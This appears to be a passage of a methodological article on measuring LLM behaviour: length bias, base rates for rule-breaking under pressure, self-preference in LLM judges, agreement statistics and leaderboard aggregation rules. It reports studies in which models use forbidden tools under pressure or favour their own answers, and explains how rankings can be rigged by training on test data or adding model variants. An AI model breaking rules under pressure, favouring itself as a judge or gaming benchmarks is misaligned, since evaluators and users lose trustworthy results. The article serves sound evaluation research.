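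Software can still estimate c given an assumption about quality, usually that quality and elaboration are unrelated. It then counts as bias any part of an answer's apparent quality that correlates with elaboration. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying mathematics has long been familiar in psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement.

The proof does not apply directly to the Arena or AlpacaEval, because they estimate a strength for each model rather than for each answer. Because a model's answers vary in length, the fit can estimate an effect of length, but only by assuming that the model's answers are not better, relative to its opponent's, on the prompts where they are longer. In the opening example, A may win 60% of the time with longer answers because the judge likes length, or because A writes more when it knows more about the subject. Adjusting the win rate to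 50% assumes the first explanation.

### Fifteen judges

Xu and colleagues then tested the correction where they knew the right answer. They assembled sets of 30 short overviews of the Moon from true and false statements, and added empty elaboration to some of them regardless of accuracy. Each set had five fully correct overviews. The test measured what share of these five the judge's verdicts placed in the top five, before and after the correction. These are nine of the fifteen judges:

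| Judge | Sets | Estimated c | Top five found, raw | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 1.78 | 50% | 82% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | 10 | 1.45 | 64% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3 | 1.32 | 60% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 5 | 1.00 | 80% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0.98 | 56% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 0.46 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 0.14 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | 0.05 | 100% | 100% |
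| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | −0.50 | 93% | 87% |

The correction helped five cheap judges by 20 to 32 points, under favorable conditions, since elaboration was unrelated to quality here. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still had an estimated c of 0.46, so Xu and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they describe verbosity bias as absent in the frontier judges. Its perfect score shows only that its bias toward elaboration was too weak to outweigh factual errors, and that bias could still matter when both answers are correct. Some of the strongest judges were also tested on only one or two sets.

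The correction did harm on SummEval, a collection of news summaries with human scores. Longer summaries tend to score higher there, and correcting for length reduced the share of top summaries found from 52% to 43%. Correction helped on LLMBar, which includes pairs built so that the worse answer looks more attractive. In one group of these pairs, GPT-4o-mini preferred the longer answer 40% of the time, but the longer answer was better in only 13% according to the human labels. Correcting for length and formatting raised agreement with the labels from 58% to 86%, but the method used other human labels to learn how much to correct.

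So an evaluator needs information beyond the original comparisons. One way to get it is to write the same content in a terse and an elaborate version and have the judge compare them. Since the two versions are equal in quality, the verdict reflects the judge's taste for elaboration. This works only if the elaboration doesn't improve the answer.

The other option is to collect some trusted verdicts, for example from people, and apply the correction only if it agrees with them at least as well as the raw scores do. In Xu and colleagues' tests, this check never applied the correction where length was a legitimate sign of quality, given ten or more trusted verdicts. But where length was misleading, it applied the correction only 59% of the time, even with 40 verdicts.

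### Choosing between raw and adjusted scores

An adjusted score is most useful to someone who will control the length anyway, such as a company whose app limits answers to a short paragraph. It also helps a developer whose new model writes longer answers than the old one find out whether anything else has improved. Both would get better evidence by asking the models for answers of the required length, as Zarei and colleagues did with summaries, and comparing those, because a statistical adjustment leaves out whatever the models lose or gain by changing the length.

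The raw score is suitable when users will see the answers unedited and have tastes similar to the judge's. If the judge is a cheap model, evaluators need to check that similarity by comparing its verdicts with some human ones.

A public leaderboard serves both kinds of reader, so it should show the adjusted and unadjusted scores, along with each model's average answer length. This matters most for pairs like Grok-2-mini and Claude 3 Opus, where the adjustment changes which model is ahead. Someone choosing between them can't tell from the scores alone whether Grok-2-mini's longer or more heavily formatted answers were padded or more helpful, and would have to read some of them.

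## Removing base rates

Suppose an evaluator tests how often two models break a rule, with and without pressure such as a tight deadline:

| | With pressure | Without pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 30% | 25% |
| Model Y | 20% | 2% |

X misbehaves more often under pressure, but the pressure changes Y's behaviour more. The rate without pressure is the base rate, which is how often the outcome occurs without the influence that the evaluator wants to measure. There are several ways to remove it. Here p is the rate under pressure and b is the base rate:

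| Measure | Formula | X | Y | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw rate | p | 30% | 20% | How often the model misbehaves under pressure |
| Difference | p − b | 5 points | 18 points | How many extra cases per 100 come with the pressure |
| Ratio | p / b | 1.2 | 10 | How many times as common misbehaviour becomes |
| Odds ratio | [p / (1 − p)] / [b / (1 − b)] | 1.29 | 12.25 | How much the pressure multiplies the odds of misbehaviour |
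| Share of the remaining room | (p − b) / (1 − b) | 6.7% | 18.4% | How much of the possible increase actually happens |

With 1,000 cases in each condition, X's 10-point lead in the raw rate and Y's 13-point lead in the difference are each about five standard errors, so both are very unlikely to be due to chance.

Someone who must use one of these models under pressure should choose Y, because it misbehaves less often there. Y is also the better choice if deadlines can be relaxed for only one model, since that would prevent 18 cases per 100 instead of 5. The difference is a poor safety score on its own, because a model that always misbehaves has a difference of zero.

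### Difference or ratio

The difference and the ratio can also rank models in opposite orders. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) gave models a safe tool and a forbidden tool for the same task, then sent them messages that raised the pressure. OpenAI's o3 used the forbidden tool in 2.2% of scenarios without pressure and 10.5% with it, a rise of 8.3 points and a ratio of 4.8. Qwen 3 8B used it in 57.8% of scenarios without pressure, so its ratio could never exceed 1.73. If its rate rose to 80% under pressure, the difference would be 22.2 points, far more than o3's 8.3, but the ratio would be only 1.4.

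Ratios are also unstable when the base rate is small. With 100 cases per condition, Y's ratio of 10 depends on only two occurrences without pressure. One occurrence would make the ratio 20, three would make it 6.7, and none would make it undefined. The 95% interval is about 2.4 to 42 for the ratio and 10 to 26 points for the difference. An evaluator who reports a ratio should therefore also report the counts.

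A ratio is more useful than a difference when the test is much harsher than ordinary use. If both rates fall to a tenth of their test values in ordinary use, the ratio stays the same but the difference falls to a tenth.

The difference from the base rate can also be negative. *GAIN* (2026) tests decisions in which a norm conflicts with a goal. People broke the norm in 10.9% of cases without pressure and 20.1% when they stood to gain personally. Gemma 3 and Qwen-3 broke it less often with the personal incentive than without it, so their violations under the incentive are not evidence that it led them to break the norm. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), by contrast, misbehaviour rose in all ten models under desperate economic conditions, by 14.8 points on average. It rose by 10.8 and 12.4 points in two Gemma models whose base rates were already high.

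### Matched controls

The base rate should come from a control condition that differs only in the influence under study. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) tested whether models act against their own moral judgments when they have an incentive to, and found that they did in 19% of scenarios. They also did so in about 10% of matched scenarios with the same options but no incentive, partly because models don't always repeat a judgment when the wording changes. The excess was 10 points (interval 2 to 18), so about half of the raw rate can't be attributed to the incentive. A stricter calculation widened the interval to include zero.

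The control in *PropensityBench* is less closely matched. A pressured run has up to 13 rounds, one without pressure and 12 with rising pressure. A single use of the forbidden tool in any round counts, but the baseline covers only the round without pressure. If o3 had an independent 2.2% chance of using the tool in every round, it would do so in 25% of scenarios even if pressure had no effect. This calculation doesn't show that pressure had no effect, because the rounds are not independent. A model that refuses once in a scenario will probably refuse again. A better control would send 12 neutral messages, so that the model had the same number of chances to use the tool.

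### Self-preference and better answers

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. The simplest measure is how often the judge picks its own answer over another model's, but a judge that writes better answers should pick its own more often. The base rate is how often its answers are actually better.

*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates the base rate from the majority verdict of three other models, called the gold judgment, and subtracts that rate from the win rate a judge gives its own answers. When Qwen2.5-72B compared its answers with Llama-3.1-70B's, it gave itself a 52.3% win rate. Llama gave Qwen 50.0%, which makes Qwen look slightly biased toward its own answers, but Qwen's win rate under the gold judgment was 54.5%, which makes it look slightly biased against them. Both gaps are small for a test with 500 prompts.

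The gold judgment is itself an estimate. On 100 prompts, it agreed with human annotators 74% of the time and gave the stronger model a win rate of 66%, compared with 63% from the annotators. A three-point error matters little for a judge with a 20-point bias but a lot for one with a two-point bias.

As with position bias, subtraction also makes a given bias look smaller when one model is much better, because win rates near 100% move less. A self-preference that multiplies the odds of winning by 1.5 raises a deserved win rate from 50% to 60%, but from 90% to only about 93%.

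Bad judges create a larger problem, because a judge that picks winners at random can show a gap without favouring itself. It would choose its own answers 50% of the time, so if they deserved to win 8% of the time, its gap would be 42 points. Chen and colleagues found a gap of 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, but only 2.1 points for the 14B version. They concluded that larger models have less self-preference, but random judging by the small model could produce a similar difference.

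### The evaluator-quality baseline

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a matched control for this:

1. Take a question on which the judge's own answer is worse than a reference answer.
2. Record the probability that the judge nevertheless votes for its own answer.
3. Replace that answer with another model's answer that is also worse than the reference, and record the probability again.
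4. Subtract the second probability from the first.

A judge that simply can't tell which answer is better should make the same mistake in both comparisons, so only the excess counts as self-preference. Two judges on AlpacaEval's prompts show how much this matters:

| Judge | Average probability of voting for its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
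| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3% | +11.9 points |

The small judge looks more than twice as biased as the large one before the correction, but only the large one shows any bias afterwards, the same kind of reversal as with X and Y. The small judge votes for bad answers about half the time, whoever wrote them, while the large judge makes fewer mistakes but makes more of them in its own favour. The reversal is unlikely to be due to chance, given samples of 1,476 and 873 questions, and it points in the opposite direction from Chen and colleagues' conclusion about model size.

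Roytburg and colleagues reran experiments from four earlier studies, covering 16 models and nine datasets. On average, the baseline accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the earlier methods measured, and 51% of the results remained statistically significant. On news summaries, GPT-4 gave its own weaker summaries a lower probability than other models' weaker summaries.

About half of the results held up under the control, so these findings do not rule out self-preference. The control is imperfect because two answers can both be worse than the reference without being equally bad. The researchers checked this by using only replacement answers with the same mistake, or only those from models of similar accuracy, and got consistent results. Most of the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the 89.6% figure may not apply to newer judges.

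### When self-preference disappears

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested ten newer models on a task without any model-written text. Each model repeatedly chose 20 story elements from a list of 200, and all ten models then scored the choices from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made them. Since every model chose from the same sentences, the judges could not recognize their own writing style.

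Seven of the ten judges gave their own choices higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's choices highly. The researchers then fitted a statistical model that accounts for how strict each judge is and how good each model's choices are. After this adjustment, the average self-preference was 0.18 points with all ten judges, and 0.003 points after they excluded Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which gave almost everything similar scores.

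Whether the self-preference effect disappears therefore depends partly on which judges are included. Excluding those two makes sense because a model that gives everything the same score can appear to favour itself in the fit if other judges rate its choices poorly. Another version of the analysis kept all ten judges and let self-preference vary by judge. It also found no significant average effect, but the differences between judges were large, so an average near zero does not mean that every judge is impartial.

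Chae and colleagues then told the judges who had supposedly made each choice. The judges scored the same choices 0.43 points higher when labelled "your own selection" than when labelled as another language model's, whether or not the label was true. An evaluator can avoid this effect by hiding authorship, but that does not help if a judge favours its own style.

### Three measures of the same bias

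Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, studied written answers to 620 questions from practising physicians. Eight models answered every question, and each then scored and ranked all eight answers without seeing who had written them. The study defines three measures:

- The own-answer win rate is the share of competing answers that a judge ranks below its own.
- Score bias is the judge's score for its own answer minus the other judges' average score for that answer, on a scale from 0 to 5.
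- Rank bias is the average rank that the other judges give the answer minus the rank its own judge gives it, so +2 means that the judge places its own answer two positions higher than the others do.

| Judge | Own-answer win rate | Score bias | Rank bias | Share of possible rank bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | +0.02 | +0.97 | 96% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | −0.75 | +2.22 | 83% |
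| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | +0.32 | +2.94 | 80% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 73.7% | +0.67 | +1.24 | 40% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30.2% | +0.64 | +0.73 | 13% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 0.00 | +0.32 | 5% |

GPT-5.6 Terra has the most negative score bias of the eight judges, yet it ranks its own answer above 93.7% of competing answers. This can happen if Terra is a strict marker. Suppose the other judges give Terra's answer 4.4, while Terra gives it 3.65 and every other answer 3. Terra's score bias is then 3.65 − 4.4 = −0.75, even though it ranks its own answer first. The scores and ranks may also differ because the judges did not have to rank answers in score order.

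The win rate can instead hide a judge's bias toward its own answers. Both Qwen judges look unbiased by this measure because their answers are usually the weakest, but they still rank those answers higher than the other judges do.

Rank bias avoids both problems, because it compares judgments of the same answer and doesn't depend on how strict a judge's scores are. But a judge can't have a large rank bias if the other judges already rank its answers near the top. They rank Claude Opus 5's answers about second on average, so its rank bias could not be much more than 1. The last column, calculated from the win rates and rank biases, divides each judge's rank bias by the largest value it could have. By this measure, Opus moves from fourth among the eight judges to first, and GPT-5.6 Sol falls from first to third. This doesn't show that Opus is the most biased judge, because its answers may really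 be the best.

All eight judges had a positive rank bias, which averaged 1.22 positions. The other judges are a biased baseline, because each also moves its own answer up and the rest down. If all eight did this equally, the other judges' bias would account for about an eighth of the 1.22 positions, leaving more than one. The effect was about as large when the judges ranked the answers without scoring criteria, and slightly smaller when they saw the models' names. The study does not yet have a complete physician review, so it shows that judges rank their own answers higher than other judges do, but not which judges are right.

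### Bias that remains after adjustment

The choice of comparison also matters for family preference, a judge's tendency to favour models from its own family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) reports 9,312 judgments in which judges from four families compared answers from all four. No judge saw its own answers.

One way to measure the bias is to compare how a judge treats its own family with how it treats the others. By this measure, Qwen has a bias of 16.0 points and Yi has none (−0.4 points). But Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. The other way is to hold the answers fixed and change the judge:

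| Family | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points |

A better correction can uncover a bias as well as remove one. After the better correction, Qwen and Yi showed the same bias as the other two families, and all four favoured their own models by 3.4 to 8.4 points. In a subset with human verdicts, accounting for those verdicts did not reduce the effect.

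*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) used human scores directly. Its regression predicts a judge's score from the human score, the judge's general strictness and whether the judge wrote the answer. After this adjustment, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still gave their own answers higher scores, while Llama 3 8B gave its own answers lower ones.

This is good evidence that the judges' scores contain something that the human scores do not, but it may not all be self-preference. The human raters' agreement beyond chance was only 0.28 on a scale where 1 is perfect. When human scores are a noisy measure of quality, a regression that controls for them removes only part of the real difference between models. The rest can look like self-preference in a strong model and the opposite in a weak one, which partly matches the pattern here.

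### When a correction removes part of the effect

A correction removes too much if it controls for the mechanism that produces the bias. Judges may favour models from their own family because the writing is familiar to them. Awuni and colleagues measured familiarity by how predictable each answer was to the judge. Controlling for it reduced the same-family effect in their regression by 61%.

Whether to make this correction depends on the question. The drop suggests that familiarity is a large part of why judges favour their own family. But someone testing whether a Qwen judge gives Qwen an unfair advantage should not control for familiarity, because an advantage due to familiarity still counts. The uncorrected figure could be too high, though, since predictable text may sometimes be better.

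The same problem can affect the other corrections:

- Chae and colleagues removed writing style from the task, so their blind test can't detect a preference for one's own style.
- In the evaluator-quality baseline, the replacement answer may come from a model in the judge's own family. If the judge favours that answer too, subtraction removes some of the bias.
- Counting a pair as a tie when the verdict changes with the display order also removes any family preference in that pair. This happened to 55.4% of Awuni and colleagues' pairs. Among the rest, the average family preference was 21.1 points instead of 6.7, though those pairs are not typical, because some judges contributed far more of them than others.

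An evaluator should therefore subtract only what would remain if the bias were gone. It makes sense to subtract the quality of an answer, which would remain, but not a judge's extra liking for a familiar phrase, which would disappear with the bias.

### Agreement by chance

Agreement between a judge and people has a base rate too, because two judges who choose independently will sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

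κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

This has the same form as the share of the remaining room in the example with X and Y. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means only the agreement expected by chance. The estimate of chance agreement is the share of comparisons in which the human picks model A times the share in which the judge does, plus the same product for model B.

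Suppose people prefer A to B in 900 of 1,000 comparisons, and two judges give these verdicts:

| | Judge P picks A | Judge P picks B | Judge Q picks A | Judge Q picks B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human prefers A | 890 | 10 | 740 | 160 |
| Human prefers B | 90 | 10 | 10 | 90 |

Judge P agrees with people 90% of the time and Judge Q 83%. But P picks A in 98% of comparisons, so its chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 88.4%. For Q it is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70%. Kappa therefore puts Q first:

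| Measure | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 90% | 83% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| PABAK | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Share of B's wins found | 10% | 90% |

P makes fewer mistakes overall but misses nine out of ten cases in which B's answer was better. Q finds nine out of ten of those cases but also picks B 160 times when people preferred A.

PABAK and Gwet's AC1 are alternatives to kappa for data in which one verdict is much more common than the other. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports them instead of kappa for this reason. With two options, PABAK is twice the raw agreement minus one, so it always ranks judges as raw agreement does. AC1 estimates chance agreement differently and also puts P first here. The choice of chance correction can therefore also change which judge ranks first.

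Kappa can look very low when nearly all the verdicts are the same. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two sets of ratings for the form of legal summaries matched exactly in 78.6% of cases and never differed by more than one point, but kappa was −0.11. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found kappas near or below zero for several judges of rare rule violations by coding agents, despite high raw agreement, and attributes them to the rarity of the violations. That explanation can be right, but it would be wrong for a judge like P, whose kappa is low because it misses most of the rare cases. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside the corrected figures.

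In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) compared raw agreement with kappa for 21 judges. On MT-Bench, kappa was 34 to 41 points lower. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but chance explains only part of it. If chance agreement were one third, as they assume, raw agreement of 85% would give a kappa of 0.78, well above the 0.48 they describe as typical. At that chance rate, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to about 65% agreement, close to the 66% that Zheng, Chiang and colleagues reported for GPT-4 with ties included. Much of the gap therefore probably comes from the raw figure leaving out comparisons that people called ties.

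The same mismatch makes a reversal on JudgeBench, a set of 350 comparisons with objectively correct verdicts, harder to interpret. Gemini 3.1 Pro leads Claude Opus 4.6 on raw agreement, 96.4% to 95.6%, but trails it on kappa, 0.841 to 0.875. The raw-agreement gap of less than one point is too small to separate the judges on so few comparisons. Evaluators can publish the full table of human and judge verdicts, including ties, so that readers can calculate whichever measure they need.

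## Combining comparisons into one ranking

Suppose a judge ranks three models' answers to five prompts. On three prompts the order is A, B, C, and on the other two it is B, C, A. These orders give the following win rates:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A beats both B and C head to head, but B has the highest average because it always beats C. If the evaluator removes C, A leads B by 60 to 40. With 1,000 prompts in the same proportions, A's head-to-head lead would be about six standard errors and B's lead on the average about four, so either lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

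The leader therefore depends on the aggregation rule, the procedure that turns the comparisons into one ranking.

### Seven aggregation rules

| Rule | What it takes in | How it ranks the models | What it assumes | Leader in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against a reference model | Comparisons with one fixed model | By the share of those comparisons won | Results against the reference model carry over to other opponents | B if C is the reference model, otherwise A |
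| Mean win rate | A win rate against every other model | By the average of those win rates | Every opponent matters equally | B |
| Borda | The order of all the models on each prompt | One point for every model placed lower | Each step in the order is worth the same | B |
| Bradley-Terry | All the votes at once, on any pairs | By the strengths that make the votes most probable | One strength per model explains its results against everyone | B |
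| Sequential Elo | The votes one at a time | By ratings updated after each vote | Recent votes should count for more | Depends on the order of the votes |
| Copeland | The winner of each head-to-head match | By the number of opponents beaten | The size of a win doesn't matter | A |
| Kemeny | The votes for each side of each match | By the order that contradicts the fewest votes | Every contradicted vote is equally bad | A |

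Borda, Copeland and Kemeny come from social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's rankings into one. Here each prompt counts as one voter. A gets two Borda points on three prompts and none on the other two, for a total of 6. B gets one point on three prompts and two on the other two, for a total of 7. Dividing these totals by each model's ten comparisons gives 60% and 70%, the same as the mean win rates. Borda and mean win rate always produce the same order when there are no ties.

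Under Copeland, A wins two matches, B one and C none. Under Kemeny, the best order is the one that contradicts the fewest votes, which here is A, B, C. It contradicts four of the 15 votes, because B and C each beat A on two prompts, while B, A, C contradicts five and B, C, A contradicts six. Checking every order quickly becomes impractical, since 20 models have about 2.4 quintillion possible orders.

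A Condorcet winner is a model that beats every other model head to head. Copeland and Kemeny always rank a Condorcet winner first when there is one, but Borda, mean win rate and Bradley-Terry may not.

### Why Bradley-Terry puts B first

*fev-bench* proves that Bradley-Terry ranks models by their average win rates when they have all faced the same opponents equally often. B has the highest average here, so it comes first. Bradley-Terry puts B 53 points ahead of A on the usual leaderboard scale.

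| Result | Actual | Predicted by the fit |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 60% | 42% |
| A beats C | 60% | 78% |
| B beats C | 100% | 82% |

The fit predicts that A will lose to B, although A won their direct comparison. If A were a little stronger than B, and B much stronger than C, A should beat C more often than B does. But A beats C less often, so no set of three strengths can match all the results. An evaluator can detect this by comparing predicted and actual win rates for each pair.

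Whether A or B should rank first depends on what information C adds. On the two prompts where A loses to B, it also loses to C, which may mean that A's answers there are poor. B never comes last. If C is an independent model of known quality, these results are a good reason to prefer B. But if C is a slightly worse version of B, A's losses to B and C count the same failure twice. Someone choosing only between A and B will get the better answer from A on three of the five prompts.

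### Which models to include

C finishes directly behind B on every prompt, as a smaller model from the same developer might. Each such model gives B another opponent that it always beats. Suppose A beats B on 80% of prompts, and B's developer then adds four such models. A also beats each of them on 80% of prompts, so its mean win rate stays at 80%. B's mean win rate rises from 20% to (20 + 4 × 100) / 5 = 84%, which puts B first.

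Something similar happened on HELM, a Stanford benchmark that originally ranked models by mean win rate. HELM scores each model on several tasks, called scenarios, and the model with the higher score wins the comparison. Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, studied the results of 37 models on 16 scenarios. The top two, OpenAI's davinci2 and Cohere XXL, changed places depending on whether the ranking included Cohere Medium, a weaker model. Developers often release a model in several sizes, so they can change the ranking in this way without intending to cheat. A developer could also change it deliberately by submitting many copies of its model, each with one added mistake per scenario.

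Perlitz and colleagues also found the ranking unreliable at the top. When they repeatedly drew new sets of tests from HELM's own, neighbouring models at the top changed places 22% of the time with datasets grouped into scenarios, as HELM did, and 14% of the time with each dataset counted separately. This instability comes from having few tests, so a different aggregation rule would not necessarily fix it.

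HELM's designers first chose mean win rate because the scenarios use different metrics, which are hard to average. In 2025, the HELM Capabilities leaderboard ranked models by mean score instead, because mean win rate depends on which models are included and reacts strongly to small differences in score, according to *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026). Adding a model doesn't change the other models' mean scores, but averaging scores assumes that a point on one test is worth as much as a point on another.

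### A rule that is hard to rig in one way and easy in another

Gordienko and colleagues nevertheless found mean win rate the hardest of four rules to manipulate. They considered a developer who trains a model on the benchmark's own test data, and calculated how many tests the developer would need to train on for the model to reach first place. They did this for every model on two benchmarks: MMLU, with 22 models and 57 subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard, with 4,507 models and 24 tasks. These are the medians:

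| Rule | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 subjects (28%) | 13 tasks (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

Under pairwise majority, a model comes first if it does at least as well as each rival on at least half of the tests.

A made-up example shows why the mean score is easier to rig than the mean win rate. Suppose a model trails the leader by an average of 20 points across 57 subjects. It needs 57 × 20 = 1,140 more points to catch up, so gaining 70 points in each of its 17 worst subjects is enough. Now suppose the ranking uses mean win rate, and that in a typical subject the leader beats 90% of the other models and the challenger beats 50%. Even if the challenger comes first in every subject it trains on, it has to train on about 80% of the subjects, or 46 of the 57, because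 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 = 90.

This is compatible with the finding about HELM. Gordienko and colleagues keep the list of models fixed and let the developer improve one of them, and mean win rate resists that kind of manipulation. It is vulnerable to manipulation that changes the list, which is the kind Perlitz and colleagues study.

The medians also describe typical models, most of which are far from first place, whereas developers would have most reason to cheat with strong models. On BIG-Bench Hard, training on five tasks or fewer could bring 0.33% of models to the top under pairwise majority, 0.49% under mean win rate and about 1% under the mean or median score. The intervals for the first two overlap widely. For strong models, mean win rate therefore still looks safer than the mean score, but not safer than pairwise majority. All these figures assume that training on a task produces a perfect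 score on it and doesn't lower scores on other tasks, which makes cheating look easier than it probably is.

### One reference model

Comparing every model with a single reference model makes the choice of opponents matter even more. In the opening example, B scores 100% against C and A scores 60% against C, so B leads if C is the reference. If B is the reference, A leads because it scores 60% against B, while B scores 50% against itself by definition.

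*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* tested on AlpacaEval whether a ranking depends on the model used as the reference. GPT-4-Turbo compared the answers of 20 models with one another, with each pair presented in both orders. The paper then ranked the models 20 times, using a different one as the reference each time. Only 20% of the models had the same rank every time. Between two rankings, an average of 61% of models kept the same rank. This measure is strict, because when two neighbouring models swap places, both count as having moved.

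The study looked for the cause in cycles (A over B, B over C, C over A), which make a judge's preferences non-transitive. For four groups of three models, these are the shares of prompts on which the judge's preferences were non-transitive:

| Group | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Large gaps between all three models | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| Best model well ahead, other two close | 6.0% | 22.5% |
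| Best two close, third well behind | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| All three close | 8.5% | 20.9% |

A judge that tossed a coin for each comparison would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo did little better than chance. Position bias affected more than 96% of its prompts but was not the only cause of cycles, because GPT-4-Turbo also produced some on prompts where swapping the order of the responses changed none of its preferences. Letting the judge declare ties made cycles more common, as did asking it to reason step by step.

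Averaging over prompts removed most of the cycles. With both display orders, no three models beat one another in a circle. But the size of one model's lead over another still depended on the reference model. GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o when GPT-4o was the reference, but led it by four points when Claude 3 Opus was (a 72% win rate versus 68%). Differences like this, along with ordinary noise, are enough to change the order of models that are close together.

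The proposed repair is a round robin, in which every model meets every other one, followed by a Bradley-Terry fit. The study compared the resulting ranking with Chatbot Arena's. Of the 190 possible pairs of models, these are the numbers that each method put in a different order from the Arena, calculated from the published correlations:

| | One reference model | Round robin |
|---|---|---|
| Without length control | 35 | 30 |
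| With length control | 17 | 13 |

The round robin corrected four or five pairs, while length control corrected 17 or 18. The comparison favours length control because the researchers used the Arena's style-controlled ranking, but an evaluator with a limited budget should probably still control for length first.

A full round robin requires many matches, since each new model has to meet every model already on the leaderboard. The study also tried a shorter tournament that pairs a new model with opponents close to its estimated strength. This takes about five matches on a leaderboard of 20 models and agreed with the Arena almost as well. In both versions, the ranking still depends on which models take part. The opening example is a complete round robin, and including C still changes whether Bradley-Terry ranks A or B first.

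### When cycles don't average out

Averaging over hundreds of prompts removes most cycles between models. When a judge ranks individual items and compares each pair only once, there is no averaging to remove cycles. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Can LLMs Rank?*, using three small language models to decide which of two homeless households, or which of two emergency patients, should have priority.

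If a judge compares all pairs of n items without ties, and item i wins sᵢ of its comparisons, the number of cycles of three is

n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ sᵢ(sᵢ − 1)/2

The first term is the number of groups of three items. The second is the number of those groups in which one item beats both others, which are the groups without a cycle. In the opening example, A has two head-to-head wins, B has one and C has none, so there are 1 − 1 = 0 cycles. If each model had one win, there would be 1 − 0 = 1 cycle.

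Pokharel and colleagues prove that cycles become rare as a list grows if the judge follows a Bradley-Terry model with evenly spaced strengths. This is because most pairs in a long list are far apart in strength and easy to judge. But for the real judges, the share of groups with a cycle stayed roughly constant as the lists grew, so this model described them poorly.

A low number of cycles doesn't guarantee a stable ranking. Of the three judges, Qwen2.5-7B gave the most repeatable rankings on all four datasets but had the most cycles on three of them. This is possible because a judge can repeat the same contradictions every time. Any ranking must contradict at least one preference in each cycle, and which one can depend on the aggregation rule.

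### Elo and the order of the votes

Suppose A and B both start at 1000 with K = 32, a value that many early model rankings used. A wins the first vote, so A goes to 1016 and B to 984. B wins the second. A's expected score was 0.546, so it loses 32 × 0.546 ≈ 17.5 points and ends at 998.5, with B at 1001.5. Each model has won once, but B leads by about three points because it won last. If the votes had arrived in the opposite order, A would lead by the same amount.

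The effect can also outweigh a real difference in wins. Here A wins six of ten votes:

| Order of the votes | Result with K = 32 | Result with K = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A's six wins, then B's four | B leads by 6 points | A leads by 7 points |
| B's four wins, then A's six | A leads by 90 points | A leads by 9 points |

Bradley-Terry puts A 70 points ahead in both cases. In the first row with K = 32, A leads by 154 points after its six wins. Elo then gives A a 71% chance of winning, so each of the next losses takes many points off its lead. A smaller K reduces the effect of the order, but the ratings then take many more votes to approach the right gap.

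*am-ELO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains how Elo and Bradley-Terry are related. Bradley-Terry finds the ratings that maximize the log-probability of all the votes. For a single vote, the slope of the log-probability is proportional to the actual score minus the expected score, which is the same quantity that Elo multiplies by K. Elo therefore takes one step uphill after each vote, based on that vote alone. The steps don't shrink over time, so the ratings keep moving around the best fit instead of settling there. Bradley-Terry adds up the slopes from all the votes, so the order of the votes doesn't affect its ratings.

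A common remedy for Elo's dependence on vote order is to shuffle the votes many times and average the resulting ratings. Liu and colleagues did this 1,000 times with 4,321 Chatbot Arena votes on 20 models from 2023. The averaged Elo ratings still placed Koala-13B above Vicuna-7B, while a fit to all the votes at once placed Vicuna higher. The two models had the same number of wins against stronger opponents, and neither came out ahead in their direct comparisons, but Vicuna had lost less often. Liu and colleagues attribute Koala's higher Elo rating to its many wins over weak models.

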